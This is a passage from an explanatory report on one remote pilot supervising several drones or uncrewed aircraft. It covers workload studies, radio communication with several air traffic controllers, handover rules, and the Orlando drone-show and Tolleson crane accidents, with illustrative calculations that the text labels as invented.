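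The explanation is plausible, but the delivery study could not test it. Its pilots had to monitor a message channel but did not have to reply, and they did not talk to launch-site staff, which they would do in their normal jobs. The study therefore left out what Adams now considers the most important source of workload. Support for the explanation comes from comparing the delivery study with other studies, which also differed in their displays, aircraft and pilots. Wing's pilots knew their software well, while the firefighting pilots used an interface that a graduate student had developed for a master's thesis.

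The effects of communication and of the number of aircraft are also hard to separate, because each extra aircraft brings more communication. Suppose, using invented figures, that each firefighting aircraft receives an instruction every two minutes, and that hearing it, carrying it out and confirming it takes 20 seconds. Four aircraft then take up 4 × 30 × 20 = 2,400 seconds an hour, or 67% of the pilot's time, just under the 70% at which performance tends to drop. Six aircraft would take up the whole hour, so communication would overload the pilot.

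The delivery pilots avoided this growth because a single command applied to the whole fleet. Pausing 76 drones takes as much effort as pausing 27, much like calling one of the OFFSET commander's plays. This advantage holds only while every drone needs the same response. If one drone has a failing motor and another is in the path of a helicopter, the pilot has to handle each problem separately, as the firefighting pilots did.

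Researchers at NASA's Langley centre reached a similar view after tests with fewer aircraft. Operators told them they could not monitor several aircraft at once and would need more automation for the routine parts of a flight so that they could deal with emergencies. One consultant who heard the results took them to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem, but Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told Aerospace America that the manageable number depends on what the operator has to do.

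Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told the m:N Working Group that European regulators limit the number of flights according to the pilot's expected workload, including when something goes wrong. One pilot typically has four aircraft, and some operators have reached ten. These limits are far below the 76 drones of the delivery study, but they allow for failures, and a pilot who can watch 76 healthy drones may still be unable to deal with three faulty ones.

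Adams and colleagues intended the delivery study as a baseline. A second phase would vary area size, drone density and terrain to find out what does make pilots perform worse, but Oregon State and Wing do not appear to have published any results from the second phase. Regulators would also need an agreed way to compare such experiments. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026), the working group was still developing measures of workload, system performance and safety in February 2026.

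## Cargo aircraft and air taxis: one pilot, several air traffic controllers

The pilots in the delivery study did not have to talk to anyone, but pilots of large cargo aircraft and air taxis will usually have to talk to air traffic controllers. This is because large uncrewed aircraft in the United States mostly fly under instrument flight rules. Under these rules, a controller keeps aircraft apart, usually by three or five nautical miles, mainly through spoken instructions. The controller gives a clearance, which is permission to fly a particular route or altitude, and the pilot reads it back and complies.

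Each controller is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, and speaks on that sector's radio frequency. A pilot in a cockpit is in one sector at a time, but a remote pilot with three cargo aircraft may have them in three sectors, with three controllers who each expect a prompt reply. In an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024), NASA's Andrew Lacher explained that this is harder than a controller's job, even though a controller may handle 15 flights or more, because the controller has to understand only one piece of airspace and the pilot may have to understand a different one for each aircraft.

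Even listening to several frequencies at once is difficult. If somebody is speaking on each frequency 40% of the time (an invented figure), a pilot monitoring three frequencies will have speech on at least two of them at the same moment 35% of the time. With five frequencies, this rises to 66%. The pilot cannot simply ignore calls to other aircraft, because pilots learn about nearby traffic and weather by overhearing them.

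Wolter, Davikoff and Rorie (2023), in *Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles (PAAV) Tabletop 4 Final Report*, give the full results of NASA's discussions with six pilots, six retired controllers and a dispatcher. The group talked through 25 imagined situations over eight days. In one, a pilot is reading back a descent clearance for one aircraft when a different controller clears a second aircraft to descend. The participants suggested these limits:

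| Situation | Most aircraft per pilot |
| --- | --- |
| Taxiing, take-off and landing | 1 |
| Missed approach or diversion | 1 |
| Aircraft on several radio frequencies | 2 or 3 |
| Approach | 5 shared by two pilots |
| Cruise, once communication is no longer a problem | 5, 7 or 10 |

The pilots were giving opinions about aircraft none of them had flown, and when asked about ratios, they most often said that it depends. But the gap between the third and last rows suggests how much of the limit they attributed to the radio.

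### Three alerts in three sectors

*DAA Use Cases for Auto-Cargo m:N Operations*, a set of scenarios for automated cargo flights, describes one remote pilot supervising five large cargo aircraft on the same route at 24,000 feet. CARGO1 and CARGO2 are in sector 1, CARGO3 and CARGO4 in sector 4, and CARGO5 in sector 7. The weather is good and the radio links work. Then CARGO2, CARGO3 and CARGO5 all receive corrective alerts, which normally leave the pilot time to consult a controller before turning.

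The pilot first asks the sector 1 controller to let CARGO2 turn. The controller agrees, and the pilot commands a 10-degree right turn. Next, the pilot asks the sector 4 controller for a different altitude for CARGO3. This controller refuses because the other aircraft is about to descend out of the way. Finally, the pilot calls the sector 7 controller about CARGO5. That controller sees more conflicts further ahead and gives the aircraft a new route, which the pilot has to upload.

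The scenario has no timings, so the ones below are invented. They are five seconds to read an alert and choose a manoeuvre, 15 seconds for a radio exchange, five seconds to command a turn and ten seconds to upload a route.

| Seconds after the alerts | Aircraft | What the pilot is doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | CARGO2 | Choosing a turn |
| 5–20 | CARGO2 | Talking to sector 1 |
| 20–25 | CARGO2 | Commanding the turn |
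| 25–30 | CARGO3 | Choosing an altitude |
| 30–45 | CARGO3 | Talking to sector 4, which refuses |
| 45–50 | CARGO5 | Choosing a turn |
| 50–65 | CARGO5 | Talking to sector 7 |
| 65–75 | CARGO5 | Uploading the new route |

Talking takes 45 of the 75 seconds. If the alerts come 55 seconds before the loss of well clear, as in NASA's 2018 experiment, CARGO5 loses well clear during the third call. The pilots in that experiment were a little quicker, sending a command to the first of two aircraft after 17 seconds, but they dealt with only one controller.

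After 30 seconds the remaining alerts would turn red, which would let a real pilot turn first and tell the controller afterwards. That could preserve the margin, but two controllers would see aircraft turn without permission, and CARGO3 would make a manoeuvre that its controller knew to be unnecessary. The calls take time, but they give the pilot information that the traffic display lacks.

The scenarios don't show whether three alerts at once are too unlikely to plan for. Suppose each aircraft has an alert every two hours, at random. A pilot with five aircraft would then see two alerts within a minute about once every 12 hours, and three within a minute about once every 960 hours. In a company with 20 such pilots on duty around the clock, one of them would see three within a minute about once every two days. Alerts should be rarer than this at 24,000 feet, where controllers separate all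 the traffic. But aircraft that follow each other along one route may meet the same traffic or storm, so their alerts are more likely to occur together.

### An advisory before the first turn

The second version begins the same way. The sector 1 controller has just approved the turn for CARGO2 when TCAS orders CARGO5 to descend. The pilot had put CARGO5 last because its conflict looked the least urgent. CARGO5 automatically starts descending at 1,500 feet a minute while CARGO2 is still flying straight.

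The pilot calls sector 7 to report the descent, goes back to CARGO2 and commands the turn, then calls sector 4 about CARGO3 and gets the same refusal as before. CARGO5 levels off once it is clear of the conflict, and the pilot calls sector 7 again. CARGO2 still needs a clearance to return to its course. Three conflicts have led to at least five radio conversations, although the pilot has commanded only one avoiding manoeuvre.

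At 24,000 feet, TCAS normally issues an advisory about 35 seconds before the closest approach, which is roughly when the aircraft lose well clear. On steady courses, that would be nearly a minute after the first alert, long after a normal call to sector 1 had ended. The early advisory therefore means that either the call ran long or the other aircraft suddenly climbed or turned. A pilot who ranks alerts once and then works down the list would miss such a change.

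It is also debatable whether the pilot should call sector 7 before turning CARGO2. The case for turning CARGO2 first is that the command takes five seconds and CARGO5 is already avoiding its traffic. But until the pilot calls, the sector 7 controller may not know why CARGO5 is descending and could order it to climb. Contradictory instructions of this kind contributed to the Überlingen collision. In 40 seconds CARGO5 would descend 1,000 feet, the usual vertical spacing between aircraft at that height.

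### Text instead of speech

Controllers and pilots can already exchange some messages as text over a data link. A pilot with several aircraft could read these messages in order of urgency, and two controllers could send instructions at the same time without talking over each other. Text also prevents mistakes caused by mishearing.

The experts who spoke to Wolter and colleagues wanted to keep voice for anything urgent, such as an order to climb or descend, because text takes longer to send and notice. Keeping voice for urgent calls leaves the cargo scenario largely unchanged. Pilots who get used to text may also miss a spoken call, and they no longer overhear other aircraft. Controllers worried that standard messages would leave out the few words they often add to explain why they want an aircraft to slow down or turn.

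Software could instead listen to the radio, recognise which aircraft a controller is calling and draft the reply. The pilots liked this idea but wanted to check each reply before it went out. That is management by consent again, and replies would still have to wait for the pilot. According to Lacher, the software would also need to judge whether an instruction is safe to follow, as a pilot does before acting on it, and this is harder than turning speech into commands.

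### Turning first and calling later

The pilots in NASA's discussions supported letting the system execute a resolution advisory automatically if the remote pilot had not responded within a set time, as long as the pilot could override it. They also wanted the system to notify the controller automatically. This could remove much of the bottleneck, because software, unlike a pilot, can transmit on three frequencies at once.

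Controllers objected that automatic announcements could play while other people were talking. They wanted the software to wait for a gap in the conversation, as a human pilot does. Even when an announcement is well timed, somebody still has to respond if the controller asks a question, such as when the sector 7 controller asks how long CARGO5 will stay at its new altitude.

In the last seconds before a possible collision, the pilot of a crewed aircraft would also act before asking the controller. But if the software manoeuvred the aircraft automatically at every corrective alert, the controller's approval would become meaningless, and the software might steer the aircraft into space where the controller has other traffic.

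### Plans that everyone knows in advance

Pilots and controllers both rank predictability among their highest priorities. If a company's aircraft always use the same routes and the controllers already know what each one will do in an emergency, the pilot has less to explain to them. An uncrewed aircraft also carries a contingency plan for a lost link. The pilot has to update this plan after every change of route, which adds work just when a storm or a conflict has forced the change.

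Ready-made plans save that work but can create conflicts. Controllers often make aircraft wait by having them circle in a stack, each at a different altitude, and tell each one when to expect to leave. If several aircraft in the same stack lose their links and have the same plan and departure time, they could all leave together on the same path. The controllers raised this danger, although they generally preferred predictable plans to detailed ones.

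Pilots and controllers also disagreed about what an aircraft should do without a link. Pilots suggested that it should turn back before entering busy airspace around a major airport, but controllers pointed out that it would then fly towards the traffic behind it. At smaller airports with a control tower, some pilots favoured an automatic landing, but controllers wanted the aircraft to break off its approach because something might be on the runway.

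### Four ways to need the controller less

In a memorandum, Lacher looks for ways to avoid most of these conversations. The ideas are for the decade after the United States introduces routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, and Lacher does not recommend any of them.

The most ambitious proposal would let large uncrewed aircraft fly much as light aircraft do under visual flight rules, which make pilots responsible for keeping clear of other traffic. Sensors and software would watch for that traffic instead of the pilot. In airspace where visual flights need no clearance, the remote pilot would not need one either. The aircraft might also fly through cloud, which visual flights may not do.

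This removes the radio bottleneck by removing a layer of protection, so aircraft would rely more on detect and avoid. The pilot of a crewed aircraft in cloud might receive a warning about a nearby uncrewed aircraft but could not see it. The memorandum also cites a US rule that bars uncrewed aircraft from transmitting ADS-B unless they have a flight plan and are talking to a controller, so the rules would have to change before other aircraft could use ADS-B to detect them. The pilots in NASA's earlier discussions preferred to keep a controller monitoring them, even when a visual approach would have been more efficient.

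Controllers could also set aside little-used parts of the airspace around airports for these flights. Small drones already get automatic permission to fly near many US airports, up to a height that local controllers choose. A similar system could work higher up. If an airliner needed the space, controllers could stop granting permission and withdraw it from aircraft that had not yet arrived, but they would still need a procedure for aircraft already inside. These areas would suit aircraft passing through or using a small landing site, but not cargo aircraft that need the main runway.

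For that runway, the memorandum suggests giving each aircraft its own pilot near the airport and sharing a pilot in between. The saving depends on the length of the flight. A 90-minute cargo flight might have a dedicated pilot for the first and last 15 minutes and share a pilot with four other aircraft for the hour between. It would use 30 + 60/5 = 42 minutes of pilot time, so the company would average 2.1 aircraft per pilot. If ten aircraft shared each pilot in cruise, the average would rise only to 2.5, and it could not exceed 3 however many shared. A 30-minute air taxi flight with ten dedicated minutes at each end, and five aircraft per pilot in between, would average less than 1.4. Pilots also have to be free when an aircraft needs a dedicated one, and a delayed arrival can easily disrupt that schedule.

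The fourth idea keeps the controller and the voice radio but gives each remote pilot all of the company's aircraft in one sector. The pilot has one frequency, one controller and one traffic picture. When an aircraft crosses into the next sector, it gets a new pilot as well as a new controller. Researchers already use this arrangement to run the background traffic in simulations. For a real company, it works only where its aircraft are close together. Twelve aircraft spread over eight sectors would need eight pilots. Controllers also split and merge sectors during the day, and may send an aircraft into a sector where the company has no pilot on duty. And because the same voice would answer for every aircraft, a controller could lose track of which one had accepted an instruction.

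Zhyla, Isaacson and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Architecture Solutions for Interoperable Crewed and Uncrewed Midterm Uam Operations*, describe another option that air taxis may get. Crewed and uncrewed air taxis would follow shared rules in special areas, where outside companies would provide services to remove conflicts before and during flight. Like the arrangement for delivery drones around Dallas, this depends on everyone taking part.

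### One supervisor and three air taxis

NASA and Wisk have simulated the arrangement that most of these ideas are meant to avoid, with ordinary controllers using their existing tools and procedures. The simulation, which Wisk (2026) announced on 15 July, connected the company's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to Future Flight Central, a NASA control tower simulator with a 360-degree view at the nearby Ames Research Center. One supervisor on the ground oversaw three autonomous aircraft on fixed instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, and spoke directly to the controllers.

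NASA and Wisk jointly wrote the scenarios, some routine and some in which something went wrong. They measured how quickly the supervisors answered the controllers, how long tasks waited, and what the supervisors knew about the situation. They measured workload with NASA's standard questionnaire and the Bedford scale, on which people rate how much mental capacity they have to spare.

Wisk says the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of one supervisor for three aircraft. Neither its announcement nor AVweb's coverage gives response times, workload scores or the number of participants. Workload scores would be especially useful for comparison, because pilots in NASA's 2018 study used the same questionnaire and averaged 66 with three aircraft. Without figures, the only support for the claim is Wisk's own statement, and Wisk needs that ratio to make its air taxis affordable.

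The short route makes the test more demanding than you would expect from the ratio alone. The two airports are about 30 nautical miles apart, so a flight at 120 knots takes about 15 minutes and is mostly departure and arrival. NASA's earlier group of experts had recommended one pilot per aircraft close to an airport. A success on this route, reported in detail, would be good evidence that they were too cautious, at least for highly automated aircraft on fixed routes. It would be weaker evidence for the cargo scenario unless the supervisors also had to deal with several controllers and several traffic alerts at once.

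According to Flying, the work also explores Wisk's proposed "Automated Flight Rules". Wisk hopes the results will help shorten and eventually digitise conversations with controllers, which suggests that even the company does not see today's voice procedures as permanent.

### Which aircraft to hand over

An overloaded pilot can pass an aircraft to a colleague. The experts who spoke to Wolter and Davikoff imagined a control room with pilots grouped by region, so that whoever took over would already know the weather and traffic. Different pilots would handle ground operations, flight near the airport and cruise. Dispatchers would sit nearby and warn of delays or storms before the pilots became overloaded.

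For planned handovers, the group suggested switching pilots after an aircraft leaves one controller's frequency and before it calls the next. Controllers try to make the frequency change when the aircraft needs no immediate instructions. The new pilot would watch over the outgoing pilot's shoulder, confirm aloud that they had control, and make the first call to the new controller. The group never agreed who would be legally responsible for a flight that several pilots had shared.

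Unplanned handovers leave less time. Pilots generally preferred to keep the aircraft in trouble and hand over the others, but they made an exception in busy airspace. If one aircraft is on approach to a major airport and another loses its link in cruise, the pilot should keep the one on approach and hand over the one without a link, because the approach would take longer to explain.

NASA's Langley centre starts from the opposite rule. Its plan for flying several small drones at once, which Michael Politowicz described to the m:N Working Group in July 2025, calls for handing an "unhealthy" aircraft to another operator so that one person can concentrate on it. Whether to hand it over also depends on how quickly the operator can deal with the problem and whether the problem needs sustained attention.

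The number of aircraft may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a pilot has one faulty aircraft and needs 20 seconds to brief a colleague on a healthy aircraft or 60 seconds on the faulty one. With two aircraft, the pilot can separate them fastest by handing over the healthy one. With five, handing over the four healthy aircraft takes 80 seconds, so handing over the faulty one is faster. The two choices take equally long with four aircraft. Langley's rule therefore makes more sense as fleets grow, provided that the fault can wait a minute. If only 25 seconds remain to resolve a conflict, there is no time to brief a colleague on the faulty aircraft, so whoever already has it, or the software, must resolve the conflict.

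A second pilot can also share the work without taking over an aircraft. In another of the automated-cargo scenarios, two pilots bring four aircraft into the same airport. One flies all four and talks to the controller, while the other watches for alerts and completes the landing checklists. An aircraft without a transponder approaches CARGO3, and the yellow alert turns red before the second pilot suggests what to do. The first pilot turns CARGO3 at once and tells the controller, who cannot see the other aircraft on the screen. The second pilot does some of the watching, but there is still only one person on the radio, and the two pilots now need time to talk to each other. Wolter and colleagues' participants suggested dedicated radio staff, who would relieve the pilot of listening but would have to pass on whatever mattered.

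### When several aircraft fail together

Langley's rule requires a spare person for every unhealthy aircraft. If four pilots share 20 aircraft and one aircraft develops a fault that occupies one pilot, the other three have 19 aircraft, or about six each. After a second fault, two pilots have nine each. After a third, one pilot has 17, and after a fourth, nobody is left for the remaining 16. Some of NASA's experts called it good practice to keep pilots on standby, even though it requires more staff.

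A shared communications outage is worse, because handing over an aircraft does not restore its link. In the system NASA's experts discussed, the aircraft also relays the pilot's voice to the controller, so when the link fails, the pilot loses both control of the aircraft and radio contact. Each aircraft then changes its transponder code and follows its contingency plan, while the pilot uses a telephone instead of the radio.

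The experts did not expect the pilot to be busiest during the outage, because a pilot can do little for an aircraft that cannot receive commands. The controllers, however, could be very busy. If the pilot needs 30 seconds on the telephone to explain each plan, five aircraft take two and a half minutes and 20 take ten. At 300 knots, the last of the 20 would have flown nearly 50 nautical miles before a controller heard where it was going. Controllers who already had the plans would need only the transponder code to know what to expect. The controllers wanted the plans sent directly to them rather than through the office that manages traffic flow.

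The aircraft would also have to keep clear of traffic using only their own sensors, since data from the ground could no longer reach them. Lacher's memorandum therefore calls for the safety case for such flights to cover the simultaneous loss of many links.

The pilot's workload rises again when the links are restored. Several aircraft may need new clearances in the same minute, and some may be about to leave their holding patterns. Staggered departure times would keep them from starting their approaches together. The experts also wanted a backup generator and a complete second control centre. These would help if the first centre lost power, but not if the fault was in the satellite or radio network that both centres used.

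## Two accidents: a drone show in Orlando and a crane in Arizona

Other things besides a shared radio network can fail for a whole fleet at once. In Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, wrong settings in the plan for a 500-drone light show made drones collide and fall, and one of them seriously injured a child. In Tolleson, Arizona, in October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane nine minutes apart. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both accidents.

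### A light show in the wrong place

In a drone show, hundreds of small drones with lights form moving pictures by following paths that software has calculated in advance. On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements set out 500 drones in a grid on a small peninsula in Lake Eola, in downtown Orlando. Each weighed a little over two pounds. One remote pilot in command was responsible for the show, which drew a crowd of thousands, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*.

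According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones failed to accept the launch data in the last minutes before take-off. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before showtime, then rebooted the fleet. After the reboot, all but two drones showed green. The crew removed those two, and the other 498 took off.

The drones did not rise in even layers as they should have. As they moved to their places in the first picture, some collided and fell, and one sped towards the audience. A drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control* reports that he needed heart surgery, according to his family. About 48 drones were affected, a tenth of the fleet. Sky Elements recovered about 42 of them, police found one, and five probably sank in the lake.

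WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local radio station's account of the final report, lists the errors behind the collisions:

- The centre of the show in the software was about 5 metres from where it should have been. The software therefore assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several paths crossed during take-off.
- The show's heading was wrong by about 7 degrees, and the misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The effect of a wrong heading grows with distance. A rotation of 7 degrees moves a drone 100 metres from the pivot by 12 metres, and one 150 metres away by 18.
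- When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The other two may have been the ones that the crew removed, in which case this error did no harm.
- The geofence, an electronic boundary around the show, had a buffer of 5 metres. Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer to 1 metre 12 days earlier, but the pilot had not updated the laptop.

According to the preliminary report, the crew also never sent the file with the final flight paths. WDBO gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the launch site and does not mention the file, so it is unclear how much the missing file contributed.

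### What the pilot could see, and when

Before take-off, a few drones did not accept data and two did not turn green. Both warnings to the pilot pointed to faults in individual drones, and the crew treated them that way. A green status presumably meant that a drone was working and ready to fly, so it could not indicate that 498 working drones were about to fly a show in the wrong place. The crew had also checked that the programming matched on all the show computers, but that check could not catch a number that was wrong on all of them.

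Comparing the planned grid with the drones' actual layout on the ground could have exposed the error. Each drone measures its own position, so software could make this comparison and block the launch if the two differ. A second person could also check the layout with a tape measure and a compass. The NTSB found that Sky Elements had no formal process for independently checking such settings. The company has since added more setup time, more training, and a check by the chief pilot or a second-in-command before each launch.

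Two FAA waivers for drone shows already require a second certificated crew member to agree to the final show plan. One lets a remote pilot fly up to 1,000 drones, and the other (FAA, 2026) allows up to 600. The second person protects the audience only by measuring something independently, because two people who read the same wrong number on the same screen will agree with each other.

The uneven lift-off was the first sign that something was wrong with the show as a whole. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give the time between lift-off and the first collision, but the drones collided on the way to their first picture, so the pilot probably had only seconds to react. After a collision it was too late to intervene, because a damaged drone may no longer respond to commands, and one that falls from 60 metres hits the ground in about three and a half seconds, or slightly more with air resistance.

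The pilot still had about 450 drones in the air and watched them by eye and through the data they sent back. The report mentions one command that could have stopped them, a pause, but it took several steps, and the crew would then have had to recover hundreds of drones from the middle of their planned paths. The pilot decided it was safer to let the show continue, and the remaining drones finished it and landed without further trouble.

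The outcome supports that decision but doesn't prove it was right. The pilot probably didn't know at the time why the drones had collided or whether more would, and the show was still too close to the audience. But the remaining drones had got through the take-off, where the paths crossed, and a pause would have left them hovering just as close to the audience.

The FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver while it investigated, according to FOX 35 Orlando, and in 2025 listed a licence suspension for multiple safety violations at the show. The NTSB also named the pilot in its probable cause. But entering a wrong position under time pressure is an ordinary mistake, and a better pilot would make it less often but could still make it. Sky Elements' own changes rely mostly on extra time and a second check.

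### Nine minutes in Tolleson

Amazon's MK30 drones deliver parcels from a depot in Tolleson, near Phoenix. Before the accident, ground crews scanned the surrounding area for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the agency's records, describes how the first drone and the crane moved on 1 October 2025, and its entry for the second drone covers the remaining events.

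| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6:58 | Ground crew finds no obstructions |
| 7:30–8:00 | Workers erect a crane about 1.25 miles from the depot |
| 9:40:10 | Second drone powers up at the depot |
| 9:47:24 | First drone departs |
| 9:49:03 | First drone's data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 9:56:25 | Second drone departs |
| 9:58:04 | Second drone begins a steep descent near the crane |
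| 9:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends |

Each drone reached the crane 99 seconds after it departed. The second drone left the depot seven minutes and 22 seconds after the first drone's data stopped. Pausing departures during that time would have prevented the second collision.

The NTSB's factual reports do not explain why nobody intervened before the second drone arrived. The supervisors may not have known that the first drone was gone, may have mistaken the lost contact for a radio fault, or may have known about the crash but seen no reason to suspect the route. The crane operator knew almost at once that something had hit the boom, stopped work to investigate, and was still investigating when the second drone arrived. The reports do not indicate that Amazon heard about the first impact in time.

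Seven minutes may not be enough time for a supervisor to notice a problem and act. In the Oregon State University study of Wing's pilots, three of six had not paused deliveries nearly six minutes after the weather report changed. A supervisor needs an alert when a drone stops reporting, and a rule for what to do next.

The reports also do not describe what the drones' sensors detected. The day was calm and clear, with ten miles of visibility. The first drone kept its heading and flew at about 200 feet until its data stopped, with no recorded attempt to avoid the crane. The second dropped 145 feet in four seconds, which looks more like a fall after an impact than an evasive manoeuvre. The crane reached about 197 feet, so a drone flying at its planned height of about 200 feet would have cleared it by only about three feet. The crane operator estimated that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet.

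The Washington Times (2025) reported that Amazon resumed deliveries two days later. Amazon said that an internal review had found no fault in its system and that it had added visual inspections to spot moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*. If the system worked as intended, its design did not protect a drone from a crane that had appeared since the morning.

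More frequent inspections shorten such a gap. Under the old schedule, the crane could have stood unnoticed for about four hours, until the midday scan. With hourly scans, a crane could still go unnoticed for most of an hour, long enough for several flights to reach it. The announced changes also address only the first collision and leave unclear how Amazon would now stop the next drone after losing one.

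### Independent failures and a shared one

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or event disables several machines that normally fail separately. Amazon had already had one in December 2024, when two MK30s crashed during testing in Oregon. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that a software update had made the drones' sensors more sensitive to rain. The drones mistook rain for the ground and switched off their propellers more than 200 feet up.

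Such failures are easy to overlook because they can leave the average number of failures unchanged. Suppose that a pilot supervises 100 drones, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of a failure that needs the pilot. (These figures are invented.) If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in an hour is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 = 9.5%

Now suppose that a tenth of each drone's risk comes from a cause that disables the whole fleet. Each drone then has a 0.0009 chance of failing on its own, and there is a 0.0001 chance that all 100 fail together. The pilot still has an average of one failed drone every ten hours.

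| Failed drones in one hour | All failures independent | A tenth of the risk shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| At least 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 4,800 |
| At least 10 | 1 in 60 million billion | 1 in 10,000 |

A fleet with a shared risk would have a fleet-wide failure about once in 10,000 hours, or every five years if it flew 2,000 hours a year. In those five years, the pilot would handle about 900 single failures, but these would give little practice for all 100 drones failing at once. If each drone took 30 seconds, the pilot would need 50 minutes to deal with them all. Colleagues could take over some of the drones, but not if their own had received the same bad update.

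Making individual drones more reliable reduces only the risk that they fail independently. A second GPS receiver, for example, protects a drone if its first receiver breaks, but not if the flight plan has the wrong coordinates.

The two accidents provide little evidence of how well software resolves conflicts between aircraft. The Tolleson accident was a failure to detect an obstacle, followed by a failure to react to a lost drone. The two drones never came near each other, so there was no conflict between them for strategic deconfliction to correct. The Orlando accident did involve conflicts between drones, but a setup error caused them. A plan can separate every path and still fail if the drones start from the wrong places. Drones that waited for a clear path, as those in the OFFSET swarm did, might have avoided some of the collisions, but they would still have flown too close to the crowd.

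### Working out why drones have stopped

When a drone stops safely, someone still has to find out what is wrong with it. The *FleetScape* experiment tested how well pilots keep track of such drones. Six experienced pilots wore a headset that showed simulated drones inspecting five buildings in a miniature 3D city. Each pilot flew three seven-minute missions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in an order that varied between pilots. A drone's automatic inspection could stop if the drone lost GPS, came close to a collision or returned to base, or if the pilot interrupted it.

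Three times in each mission, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots how many drones had stopped, why each had stopped, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute. They scored the answers from 0 to 1. The pilots also rated their workload on the ten-point Bedford scale.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many have stopped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
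| Why they have stopped | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| How many will stop soon | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Workload | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Most of the drop in scores came between five and ten drones. Scores for the first two questions were slightly higher with 15 drones than with ten, but they varied so much between pilots that the difference means little. Scores for questions about the inspection's progress fell much less, from 0.76 with five drones to 0.70 with 15. The pilots still knew roughly how the job was going when they had lost track of the drones in trouble. Judged only by the number of points inspected, 15 drones would seem the best choice.

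The test partly measured memory, because in real work the pilots could have looked at the status board. GPS errors also became more common as the fleet grew, so the pilots had more stopped drones to remember. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only six pilots. But a pilot who doesn't know that a drone has stopped has no reason to check the board, and the simulator left out the radio delays and poor data that would make the task harder in practice.

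Pilots also had to recover drones one at a time, because they could fly only one by hand while the others carried on automatically, held their position or returned home. One pilot described flying a drone that had lost GPS to a more open space before switching the automation back on. If each recovery took 40 seconds (an invented figure) and all 15 drones lost GPS together, recovering them all would take ten minutes, three minutes longer than the whole mission. With 15 drones, the pilots intervened by hand less and left more to the software. One pilot called five drones comfortable and ten a stretch, and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

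Some of the pilots suggested putting drones into groups and controlling each group as a unit. Grouping could also help with diagnosis. If 12 drones lose GPS within a few seconds, software could issue a single GPS alert instead of a separate alert for each drone. The pilot would then start by looking for what the 12 have in common. The software would still have to list other faults separately, or a failing battery on a thirteenth drone could easily go unnoticed.

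### Stopping the whole fleet

A pilot can give a fleet-wide command without first diagnosing each drone. But the command relies on the link, the navigation and the empty space around the drones, and any of these may be part of the problem.

An accident in Melbourne in July 2023 is the best-documented example. Soon after 500 show drones took off, the pilot noticed that some were out of position. The drones still flew automatically to the show area over Victoria Harbour, where they began to collide. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold position and tried to bring the worst-affected drones back one by one. While many were holding, the control computer lost its connection to almost 400 drones, and most of these came down in the harbour. The show lost 427 drones in total, according to ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), a summary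 from Australia's transport accident investigators.

The wind had exceeded the drones' limit shortly after launch. The order to hold position came too late and was of little use to drones that the wind was pushing out of position. The control screen displayed the wind speed, but the pilot did not know it was there, and the software had no alert for excessive wind. An alert before the drones left the launch area might have prevented most of the losses.

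A pause can still be useful. In Tolleson, pausing departures was both the safest command and the simplest, because the second drone had not taken off. Pausing departures causes little disruption and creates no danger in the air, so a supervisor should be able to do it on suspicion alone. A command that affects drones in flight needs more care, because in Orlando a pause would have left many drones hovering close to the audience.

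A pause also works better when the pilot can limit it to part of the fleet. After the first drone disappeared, Amazon needed to stop flights only on routes past the crane. Drones flying in other directions faced no extra danger from the crane and could have continued.

### Launching a few first

Staggered launches limit how many drones a hidden fault can affect before someone notices it. In Tolleson, the nine-minute gap between flights should have been enough. If the drones had instead left once a minute and a supervisor had acted 90 seconds after the first impact, three more drones would already have departed. All three would have been lost if the supervisor had only stopped departures, but ordering drones on that route to hold would have saved two.

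But a gap between flights helps only if what happens to one drone can change the next one's flight. Software could close a route automatically when a drone on it stops reporting, and reopen it once a person has found out why. If one flight in 1,000 lost contact harmlessly, a depot with 400 deliveries a day would close a route unnecessarily every two or three days. Those closures seem worth accepting to avoid sending a second drone into the same crane.

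A light show is harder to stagger, because the audience has come to see all the drones at once. Test flights are the nearest equivalent. After the Melbourne accident, the operator began flying individual drones to measure the wind before each show, and it now requires two approved pilots. A single test drone would probably not have revealed the crossing paths in Orlando, because there would have been no other drone for it to hit. Sending a few drones to the corners of the show area might have revealed that the whole show was too close to the crowd.

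Software updates can be released in stages too. The Oregon crashes happened during testing, so the fault destroyed two test aircraft. Amazon then halted deliveries in Texas and Arizona. If Amazon had sent the update to every drone on the same day, the fault might have appeared in the first heavy rain over a city.

### Landing without the pilot

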